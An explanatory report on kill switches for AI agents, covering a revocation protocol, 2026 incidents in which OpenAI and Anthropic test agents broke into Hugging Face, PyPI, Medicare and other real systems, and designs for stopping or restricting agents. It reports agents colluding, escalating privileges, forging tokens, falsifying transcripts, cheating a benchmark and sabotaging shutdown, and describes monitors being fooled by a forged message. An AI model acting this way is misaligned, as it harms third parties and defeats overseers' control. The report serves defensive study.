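### How Zhu and Wang would prove that authority has ended

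Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that traces each job back to one or more roots, which are original grants of authority, such as the company's decision to let its pricing team buy advertising. The protocol takes the following steps to stop everything done under that grant.

1. A central ledger retires the pricing team's grant. After this, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge authority under it. In the same step, the ledger fixes a list of the systems that the authority can reach and the messages already in transit under it.
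2. The software finds every carrier that is using the retired grant, including the queued payment and the reservation.
3. Each receiving system installs a fence, a rule that refuses any further action under the retired grant.
4. Each system issues a receipt for every relevant action that it accepted before its fence was in place, and makes sure that none of them can lead to further actions.
5. The software accounts for every message on the list. Each must have exactly one ending, which is that a known system accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
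6. Each system signs a report of its fence, its unfinished work and its messages. A verifier combines the reports and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

Work under a retired grant can continue until the retirement reaches each system. Suppose the ledger retires the grant at 9:20:00 and the price database installs its fence at 9:20:05. The database may accept a price change under the old grant that arrives at 9:20:03, but it must issue a receipt if it does. It must refuse a change that arrives at 9:20:06. The database uses its own log to determine whether a change came before the fence, so the result doesn't depend on whether its clock agrees with the ledger's.

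Messages need separate treatment because two honest reports can hide one. The pricing system may report truthfully that it has no work left, just after sending a message. The booking system may report truthfully that it has no such work, just before receiving it. The protocol therefore compares three lists. If $T$ is the list of messages in transit when the ledger retired the grant, $O$ the messages that systems report having sent, and $B$ the messages for which systems report an ending, the verifier requires

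$$O=T=B$$

message by message. Comparing only the totals would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate would cancel out.

The verifier returns "not stopped" if it has evidence of any live job, even if other information is missing. If it has no evidence of a live job but a report is missing, outdated or contradictory, it returns "cannot tell". Waiting longer never changes either result to "stopped".

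### A worker with two sources of authority

Zhu and Wang use the example of a shared worker with authority from two roots, A and B, to explain why the protocol is needed. The company wants to retire A. Shutting down the worker would also end valid work under B. But if the company keeps the worker running, jobs from A can continue under the worker's general right to operate, which Zhu and Wang call laundering A's authority.

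The proposed solution is to record, for every job, which combinations of roots would be sufficient and which combination the job is using. In the example, A is the pricing team's grant and B is the warehouse's. The booking agent has four jobs when the operator retires A.

| Job | Sufficient authority | In use | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the advertising slot | A | A | The job must end |
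| Book delivery vans | B | B | The job continues |
| Order packaging | Either A or B | A | The job may continue if it first switches to B |
| Pay a joint invoice | A and B together | A and B | The job must end |

The packaging order is the difficult case. Although B would also have been sufficient, the order can continue only if the system makes a fresh decision under B, confirms that B's grant is current, and switches the job over in a single step. The job must stay exactly the same, so nobody can use the switch to order more packaging. The system then issues a single-use receipt. Any sub-task the job has created needs its own switch or must be part of the same one.

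A plain list of roots for each job isn't enough. The packaging order and the joint invoice would both list A and B, but only the packaging order can do without A.

### What the tests establish

Zhu and Wang wrote a working version of the protocol and 17 test cases, each with an expected outcome. In the most useful cases, a separate worker process had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

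| What the controller did | Late actions that went through |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelled the task, retired the authority and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

Only the fence made the difference. It also held when the researchers restarted the system and when a process that had started before the shutdown tried to act on outdated information. In another case, the software correctly moved a job from A to B after B's own grant had been renewed. All 17 cases ended as expected.

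A second program, which shared no code with the first, checked the records of all 17 cases and reached the same outcome in each. The researchers then altered records in 44 ways, for example by changing the order of events so that a message was sent after the shutdown. They also recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, so the program could detect the changes only by checking whether the events still made sense. It rejected all 44 altered versions.

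The numbers are small because the tests demonstrate particular situations, and they can't provide a failure rate. Zhu and Wang chose the cases, the expected outcomes and the alterations, and they wrote both programs. The tests used no network or real provider, and the "actions" were entries in a local file, so nobody yet knows how the protocol would perform with a real payment service or queue.

The paper also proves that the verifier never wrongly returns "stopped", provided that the list of systems includes every route by which the authority could act, and that every receiving system enforces its fence and reports accurately. The pricing agent's forgotten database key would break the first condition if nobody had listed that route. The verifier could then return "stopped" while the agent was still copying customer records.

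If a service offers no fence and reveals nothing about its unfinished work, no protocol can confirm that all action under a revoked authority has stopped. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing two hypothetical versions of such a service. One has no work left, and the other has a delayed job that will still act under the revoked authority. The two look identical from outside, so any verifier must give the same answer for both. "Stopped" would be wrong for the second, so the only safe answer is "cannot tell", even when no work is left.

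That answer could be common in practice, because the advertising seller would have to build a fence and issue signed reports for the company's benefit, and many outside services have little reason to do so. A service that never answers can delay the result indefinitely. The operator would then have to contain the uncertainty another way, such as by asking the company's bank to refuse payments to that seller.

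### Stopping does not undo

Some harms keep growing after the agent has stopped. If the pricing agent sets the shipping price to $1 at 9:18 and every system has blocked the agent by 9:21, the company will still sell shipping for $1 until someone changes the price in the database.

Zhu and Wang state that "stopped" in their protocol means only that the retired authority can cause no new action in the systems on the list. Earlier actions may not have been reversed, the task may not be in a sensible state, and some processes may still be running. Khan's gate likewise can't call back a payment once it has released it to an outside service.

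Reversing an action takes a new action, which needs its own authority. Zhu and Wang point to sagas, a database technique from 1987 in which developers define the compensating action for a long transaction themselves, because cancelling the transaction doesn't produce one. A reservation may only need to be cancelled, but to correct the $1 price, the company has to restore the old price and decide whether to honour the orders customers have already placed.

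Clean-up under the retired grant will fail once the fences are in place, just as a rollback that uses a revoked token will. The company therefore has to arrange separate permission for clean-up before an incident.

It is safer for an administrator to correct the price after the database has installed its fence, because before then a late message from the pricing agent can set it back to $1. The administrator can then use the database's receipts as a list of what to repair. The receipts show which changes the agent made during the shutdown, but not whether a colleague has since changed one of those prices for a good reason, so restoring every old value automatically could introduce new errors.

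## What do incidents and tests show about whether these switches work?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents show whose access the agents used, who noticed and what ended the break-ins. They can't show how often an agent in an ordinary company would break into other systems, because they all began during internal training or testing with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The incidents weren't set up to test a kill switch, and neither company's report mentions using a commercial one, so any judgement about what an identity-based switch could have stopped is an inference.

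### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI says that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

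The agents first found each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied their behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers.

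OpenAI had deliberately given many agents the same Artifactory credential. On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to turn it into administrator access and created accounts of their own. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. An internal team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The agents carried on until their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July.

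On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It then removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the vulnerable routes. Of these incidents, this one came closest to a real use of an identity-based kill switch. OpenAI reports no case of the revoked credentials working again.

But OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, which had been online for less than two days. On 9 July, the server issued year-long access tokens to callers who had not identified themselves, so revoking an agent's identity would not have kept it from getting a token.

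At Hugging Face, the agents started with credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, including 14 in a single public dataset. They used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to obtain production credentials and administrator-level access. OpenAI had not granted any of this access and did not know about it.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained it without knowing who was responsible. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company closed both routes by which the agents had run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack only on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.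 The defenders' actions may not fully explain why the attack ended, because many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July for reasons METR doesn't know.

An identity-based switch could probably have helped most on 27 June. With a separate identity for each agent, responders could have cut off the ones scanning the network and let the rest of the evaluation continue, which might have made the on-call staff more willing to act. By 9 July the switch would have done less, because Artifactory was giving tokens to anonymous callers. Ending the runs, or blocking all their traffic to Artifactory, would have been more reliable.

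No switch at OpenAI could have revoked the Hugging Face credentials. The agents had also left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent, that program would presumably have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it.

### From alarm to shutdown on 19 July

OpenAI eventually found the breach because of an alarm about a separate attack on its own infrastructure. In that attack, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage. They used it to forge administrator tokens. Revoking one of those tokens would have achieved little, because the agents could forge another as long as the server trusted the key.

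| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about unusual identity-related requests |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud storage service |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
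| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete the account created at 16:48 |

The shutdown began five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm. At two calls a second, the invented company's pricing agent could have made about 40,000 calls in that time. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which may have given the agents a way to interfere with the monitoring.

The administrator account remained for more than seven hours after the shutdown began, which shows that stopping an agent's execution and revoking its authority are separate operations. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

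OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work involving the internal model family behind the breach was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version of the model. In late August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task.

The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified parts, where the agent had run a different command from the one shown. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both findings may be correct if the monitors used a separate record. A kill switch that relied only on the agent's transcript could miss a command that should have triggered it.

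### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into real systems at three organisations. The exercises required the models to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment.

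In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real, but this didn't lead it to stop the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 registered an email address, opened an account at PyPI (a public registry of Python software), and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials it took from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

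In the sixth run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real. That is welcome, but a deployer can't rely on it as a kill switch, because the other two models explained away similar evidence and continued.

The agents got in through weak passwords and services that required no login, not through accounts Anthropic had given them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the internet connection existed. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began its review. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

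Revoking Claude's own credentials would therefore probably have done little to protect the organisations it attacked. PyPI could have disabled the account Claude had registered, but that would not have stopped copies of the package that other systems had already downloaded. Blocking all outgoing connections from the test environment would have prevented all three incidents without needing to identify the agent.

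The six harmful runs were about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed, which gives a rough idea of how rare such cases can be. At the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a detector that caught all six would also flag about 141 harmless runs.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June local time), an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) says the agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

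OpenAI wrote in an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The agent read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file.

Accounts differ on whether the agent also read credentials. OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that it did, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, a Portuguese news report from October, lists credentials among the things the agent consulted. If the agent did read any, Services Australia would have to replace them even though the agent stopped long ago.

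OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, then waited 30 days to tell Services Australia. It sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

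Nobody knew about the access until August, so nobody could have revoked anything in response before then. The agent presumably stopped when its run ended. An identity-based switch at the target would have been less useful here than in the other two cases, because the agent had no account there for Services Australia to disable. OpenAI could have cut the agent off through its own gateway, one that identified each agent and controlled its internet access, but only if someone had noticed what the agent was doing.

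### Detection took days or months

| Incident | Unauthorised access began | The agents' operator found out | Gap | Did the target notice by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April (earliest) | 24 July | About three months for the earliest | No, at the two organisations Anthropic had reached |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | No |

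In the earlier example of a slow revocation, the agent's token remained valid for 30 minutes. Adding that to the nine-day gap in the Hugging Face case would lengthen the gap by about 0.2 per cent. Faster revocation would therefore have made almost no difference to these incidents unless someone had also detected them sooner.

Sometimes, though, the problem was how people responded to an alarm. On 27 June, OpenAI staff correctly traced an alarm to the evaluation but let the run continue. On 19 July, OpenAI had an alarm but took more than five hours to start the shutdown. Faster detection would have helped in these cases only if the people who received the alarms had also acted sooner.

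The agents often used identities that belonged to someone else. OpenAI says that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, its GPT-5.6 Sol model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. The token was for GitHub, a code-hosting service, and disabling the OpenAI agent's own identity would not have invalidated it. The nine-second database deletion at PocketOS had a similar cause, but it happened in an ordinary deployment rather than a test.

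KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports Kwon's testimony that an alarm now sounds at OpenAI when a model in training uses the internet in a way it isn't supposed to. The alarm let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is far faster than 84 days, but the alarm did not prevent the hack.

### Ordinary deployments and what companies say about them

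OpenAI expects its customers' agents to behave better than the ones in these tests. After the breach, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that running the model with a commercial product's instructions and harness could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but they are a good reason not to treat the incidents as typical of office agents.

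Identity-based switches may also work better in ordinary companies, where agents work mostly through accounts that the company issued and can revoke. The agents in these incidents, by contrast, did most of their damage through access nobody had given them.

Two vendors' surveys suggest that many companies would still struggle to stop a rogue agent or assess its impact quickly. Kiteworks reports that 60 per cent of organisations cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. In WanAware's survey, nine in ten respondents said they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent said they could measure the impact within minutes. A company may be able to find an agent without being able to stop it or list the systems it has changed.

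These figures show how prepared companies believe they are. "Quickly" could mean ten seconds to one respondent and an afternoon to another, and vendors benefit from results that make customers worry. Respondents' high confidence that they can find rogue agents is the hardest result to accept. OpenAI had monitoring tools and on-call responders, yet Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. A company could check its own answer by deploying a harmless agent without telling its security team, then timing how long the team takes to find it and cut off its access.

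### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to examine the agents' reasoning and actions. IT Brief UK describes another OpenAI monitor, which tracks where a whole session is heading and can pause it. That monitor could help against an attack whose individual steps look harmless, such as requests to a package server.

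The claim about the earlier warning is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack in detail, so it knew what the monitor had to find. The monitor might do worse on an unfamiliar attack. Even then, the warning would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. If they had met those targets in July, they would have paused the agents with most of a day to spare.

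METR's investigation is the most detailed outside check of these incidents. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. It analysed them largely with AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says it stands by its conclusions about how the agents in the incidents behaved. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned fixes, so the report is not independent evidence that the new monitoring or shutdown tools work.

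According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for investigations that go further, examining which safeguards were active and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes. Anthropic has said it is discussing with METR an independent review of its own incidents, including access to all the transcripts.

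The evidence described so far for commercial kill switches is mostly vendors' documentation, demonstrations and speed claims. The laboratory tests of stop controls covered open-source frameworks and research prototypes, so their results don't directly apply to products from Okta, ServiceNow or CrowdStrike. The 2026 incidents don't show how well those products work either. In those incidents, OpenAI could revoke the credentials it knew about, but its agents then found access it didn't know about.

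## When should an agent be stopped outright, and who decides?

OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after the alarm of 27 June. A clear rule for when an alarm justifies a stop might have made a difference, but a faster kill switch would not have, because nobody chose to use one.

Vendors and researchers disagree about when an agent should be stopped outright. Some want software to stop a suspicious agent immediately. ServiceNow wants the response to depend on the business process at stake. Check Point, a security company, would redirect most misbehaving agents to a safe alternative. Others would give agents so little access that operators would rarely need to stop them.

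### Weighing a needless stop against the harm

Suppose an alarm suggests that an agent is causing harm, and let $p$ be the probability that the alarm is right. Stopping a harmless agent costs the company $C$ in lost work and staff time. Leaving a harmful agent running costs $L$, the loss that a stop would avert. The expected cost of stopping is $(1-p)C$ and the expected cost of carrying on is $pL$, so stopping is cheaper when

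$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

If a needless stop costs $5,000 and a stop could prevent a loss of $500,000, the company should stop the agent once the probability of harm exceeds about 1 per cent. If the possible loss is only $10,000, the threshold rises to about 33 per cent.

In the earlier false-alarm example, slightly under 1 per cent of the alarms were real. For the agent that could lose $500,000, stopping on every alarm would roughly break even, although about 99 stops in 100 would be needless. For the agent that could lose $10,000, each stop would cost about $4,950 on average and prevent an expected loss of about $98.

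$L$ includes only the harm a stop can still prevent. Once the PocketOS agent had sent its deletion command, $L$ for that deletion was close to zero, whatever the database was worth. A slow switch also lowers $L$, because more of the harm happens before it takes effect.

$C$ can change from hour to hour. Stopping the invented company's pricing agent may cost almost nothing at three in the morning but far more than $5,000 at the start of a sale. The company will have to guess all these figures, but rough guesses are still useful, because a 10 per cent chance that an alarm is right is well above one of the two thresholds and well below the other.

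### Stopping at once and automatically

The main argument for stopping agents automatically is speed. Garrett Gross of the security company Portnox argues in the August commentary for SC Media that companies should cut an agent off automatically as soon as its behaviour drifts outside policy, instead of discovering the damage in a review weeks later. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Berkeley risk-management profile for agents similarly recommends automated emergency shutdowns when an agent crosses a set threshold, and manual shutdown only as a last resort.

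The Berkeley profile also cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 out of 100 tests. This is a good reason to keep the switch out of the agent's control, but a switch that a person operates can also be out of the agent's control.

Whether software should wait for a person depends on how much harm the agent can do in the meantime. Let $H$ be the loss that occurs while the person decides. If that person always decides correctly and their time costs nothing, stopping without asking is better when

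$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose each harmful call costs $10 and approval takes two minutes. An agent making two calls a second can make 240 calls in that time, so $H$ is $2,400. If $C$ is $5,000, software should stop the agent without approval only when the estimated probability of harm is at least 68 per cent. If the agent could send a single irreversible payment of $500,000 in those two minutes, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent. The same company could therefore reasonably automate the switch for its payment agent and have a person decide whether to stop its pricing agent.

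Some products already stop agents automatically. SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026) describes a system that learns what is normal for each application and agent, treats anything else as unauthorised, and halts the agent mid-execution. The company says the system analyses more than a billion events a day, but that figure doesn't measure how often its decisions are right. The system could also halt an agent the first time it attempts a legitimate new task, because it hasn't yet learned that the task is normal.

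Automatic stopping also can't prevent harm that the monitor misses. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, Trust3 AI's switch can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. In a single score, good marks on some measures can hide a serious failure on another, as with the weighted votes in Besanson's simulation. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) gives an example from one vendor's documentation. The software quarantines a message when its combined risk score reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be asking for credentials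 scores only 0.38 if it shows no other warning signs, so it gets through.

Zabolotnii compared a combined score with a set of separate checks, any of which could block an action. He used 174 invented cases in which a coding agent proposes to write to a file. With the example weights and threshold he had published, the score let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After he tuned it using the correct answers, it matched the separate checks on every case. Under the conditions he studied, a score can therefore work only if the threshold is low enough for any one warning to block the action.

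He then had another company's model write 124 new cases without seeing the rules. This time, the separate checks and the tuned score both let through 35 of the 79 harmful actions, because neither included a check for the problem, and improving the decision rule can't make up for a missing check.

Attackers can also manipulate the score. Zabolotnii cites a research system that used a monitoring model to rate tool calls out of 10 and held any call rated 3 or higher for human review. When its developers inserted a forged user message, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the rating fell below 3, low enough for the call to skip review.

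### Restricting the agent in steps

ServiceNow argues that the response should grow with the risk. Bhakti Pitre, who leads its AI security products, said of the kill switch, "It's not on and off," in an interview at Okta's September conference (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. If an attacker gets an agent with a 10 per cent discount limit to give 100 per cent discounts, she would shut the agent down.

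According to Pitre, ServiceNow can show which business processes rely on an agent, and Veza's technology can cut back overly broad permissions. Knowing which processes a shutdown would disrupt could help an operator estimate $C$, which a security team usually can't do from alarms alone. But her discount example is an easy case, because if the sales system refused discounts above 10 per cent, the attack would fail and the agent could keep serving other customers.

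Several products offer options short of a full stop. Axios reports that MuleSoft's switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. TechRadar says Straiker's switch can suspend an agent, remove its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline completely.

To see when a partial restriction is worthwhile, suppose an agent orders stock and pays suppliers. Stopping it entirely costs $5,000 if the stop is needless and prevents a $500,000 loss if it is necessary. Blocking only its payments costs $500 if needless and prevents $300,000 of that loss if necessary. The agent could still cause the other $200,000 in losses, for example by placing bad orders.

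| Probability of harm | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of blocking payments | Expected cost of a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | $700 | $4,995 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $2,495 | $4,950 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $20,450 | $4,500 |

The company should leave the agent alone when the probability is 0.1 per cent, block its payments at 1 per cent and stop it at 10 per cent. Blocking payments becomes the best option at about 0.17 per cent, and stopping the agent becomes the best option at about 2.2 per cent. Between those two figures, a company with only an on-off switch would have to choose between two worse options.

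Zabolotnii's scheme includes more varied steps. The system can retry an action, switch to another component, pass the decision to a person, wait in a safe state or stop. In his example, an agent is preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The system first refreshes the list. It then sends the order to a qualified clinician, even if every tool call is within the agent's permissions. If no clinician can respond in time, the system waits or stops, and never approves the order by default.

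Partial restrictions leave the agent running, which is a serious weakness. The agents in the Hugging Face breach looked for other routes when they hit obstacles, and an agent that loses its payment tool might do the same. The $300,000 figure in the example is right only if it doesn't. If an operator suspects that an agent is working around its controls, a full stop is much safer.

### Redirecting the agent

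Check Point distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that pursue their own task too eagerly. ETN, a Finnish technology news site, reports that the company wants software to stop hijacked agents immediately, because people can't react fast enough. Check Point considers overeager agents much more common. When an overeager agent meets an obstacle, it may use a tool it shouldn't, delete files or take data from a forbidden source. Check Point would block the action and offer the agent a safe way to continue.

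Stopping the agent would also end its useful work, perhaps halfway through a software migration or a customer's request. Check Point warns that if security controls interrupt people's work too readily, they will find ways around the controls. That would make the controls less effective against harmful agents too.

In Check Point's own experiments, offering a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions outright, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. ETN gives no figures and notes that the company ran the experiments in a research environment and didn't test a commercial product.

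*Environment Steering* (2026) reports numbers for a similar comparison. It applied rules about how an agent may use and pass on data, and varied only what happened after the agent broke one. The agent ran on Qwen3 235B and faced tasks containing attacks.

| What happened after a violation | Successful attacks | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|
| The run ended | About 0% | −36.2% |
| The agent received a general warning and could try again | About 0% | −10.5% |
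| The agent received an explanation of the particular violation and could try again | About 0% | +6.5% |

Attacks failed equally often in all three versions because the rules blocked the forbidden action regardless of what came next. The explanation improved task success because it helped the agent return to its original job after following an attacker's instruction.

These results make Check Point's distinction seem less clear, since agents that had acted on an attacker's instruction could recover and finish their work. The distinction is also hard to apply during an incident, because the log may show the same attempt to read a forbidden file whether the agent was hijacked or overeager. An overeager agent can also do just as much damage. ETN's example of overeagerness is the Hugging Face breach, and few people would have wanted to let those agents keep running and only give them suggestions.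 The size of the possible loss is a better guide to whether to stop an agent than the reason it misbehaved.

Redirection depends on accurate rules. *Environment Steering* found that one model, Kimi K2.5, completed fewer office tasks in another benchmark because the automatically written rules were too strict. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against attackers who adapt during a conversation, compared two guards that check an agent's calls before they change anything. Among episodes that had a blocked call, 91.7 per cent still reached a safe outcome with the more precise guard, compared with 64.6 per cent with a guard based on a checklist.

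The checklist also blocked at least one call in 24.7 per cent of harmless episodes, compared with 2.6 per cent for the other guard. Some of those blocks were correct, such as when the agent had skipped a required confirmation. But in 101 harmless episodes the checklist never approved a call that the agent was entitled to make, and 100 of those episodes failed.

*When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A supervising program blocks a tool call, which produces an error. The program records the error as evidence of trouble and blocks the next attempt because of it, which produces another error. Making the supervisor back off in response to feedback reduced the blocking and could restore the agent's success. For an agent running on Google's Gemini, backing off moderately worked best.

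But a supervisor that relaxes after repeated failures could also help an attacker, who may only have to keep trying. A safer design limits the number of attempts. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard model checks each action proposed by an agent that operates a computer. If the guard rejects an action, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action. If the guard approves none of the proposals within a fixed budget, the run ends. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also recommend a fixed access policy at the gateway for when guidance isn't enough.

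### Granting less access from the start

Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-control company Teleport, argues in TechInformed that companies relying on a kill switch have already made a mistake. He says a properly governed agent never gets the access it would need to do harm, "so there is nothing to kill". He wants a trusted runtime to check every action against the task, the resource and the policy, and refuse anything outside those limits.

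His case is strongest for harms that a single call can cause, because no switch that reacts to the call can prevent them. Limiting access also helps in milder cases. If a company reduces the most an agent could lose from $500,000 to $10,000, the stopping threshold rises from 1 per cent to 33 per cent, so the company can ignore many alarms that would otherwise justify a stop.

The difficulty is working out, before the agent starts, which permissions each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that does this. It grants the agent a permission only if three components all allow it.

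1. A fixed list sets the most that any agent in a given department may have.
2. A small language model reads the description of the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
3. A set of rules forbids dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to the web, except in departments whose work requires both.

The test used 600 invented tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Noyan had a list of which of 15 permissions each task required. He trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. To measure exposure, he weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 had a total exposure of 31.

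The department lists alone removed 27.9 per cent of that exposure. Adding the model raised the figure to 84.4 per cent. The rules against certain combinations of permissions removed no more, because the model never granted a forbidden combination. The model is small enough to run on the company's own machines, and Noyan trained it in about 14 minutes. It classified permissions about as well overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, and granted fewer unnecessary ones.

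The 84.4 per cent figure overstates the system's benefit in two ways. Its baseline is an agent with every permission, but many companies already limit agents by department. When compared with an agent limited in that way, the model removed 78.3 per cent of the remaining exposure. The figure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed as a benefit. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed.

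Noyan decided before the experiments that a usable system should deny a needed permission to fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. His best attempt, which used a fixed list of approved recipients for external email, still denied a needed permission to 18 per cent of tasks. At a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day, the 23 per cent rate would mean 230 requests for extra permission. At two minutes each, approving them would take more than seven and a half hours a day.

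Noyan also tested what happens if an attacker gets past the model, so that only the department lists and the rules about combinations remain. The rules then reduced exposure in three departments but also blocked legitimate work in all three.

| Department | Exposure removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |
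| Customer Success, Finance, Legal and Compliance | 0% | 0 |

The Data and Analytics tasks show why. One rule forbids an agent to both read uploaded files and send web requests. Every department's list includes permission to read uploaded files, so the rule took web access away from agents that needed it and had no uploaded file to read. In total, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair.

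Noyan suggests applying these rules while the agent works. An agent could then use either permission, and the system would block it only if it tried to use the other as well. This should avoid nearly all the mistaken blocks, but he hasn't tested it. It would also need an enforcement point that the agent can't bypass. Withholding a credential doesn't require one, because the agent never has the credential to misuse.

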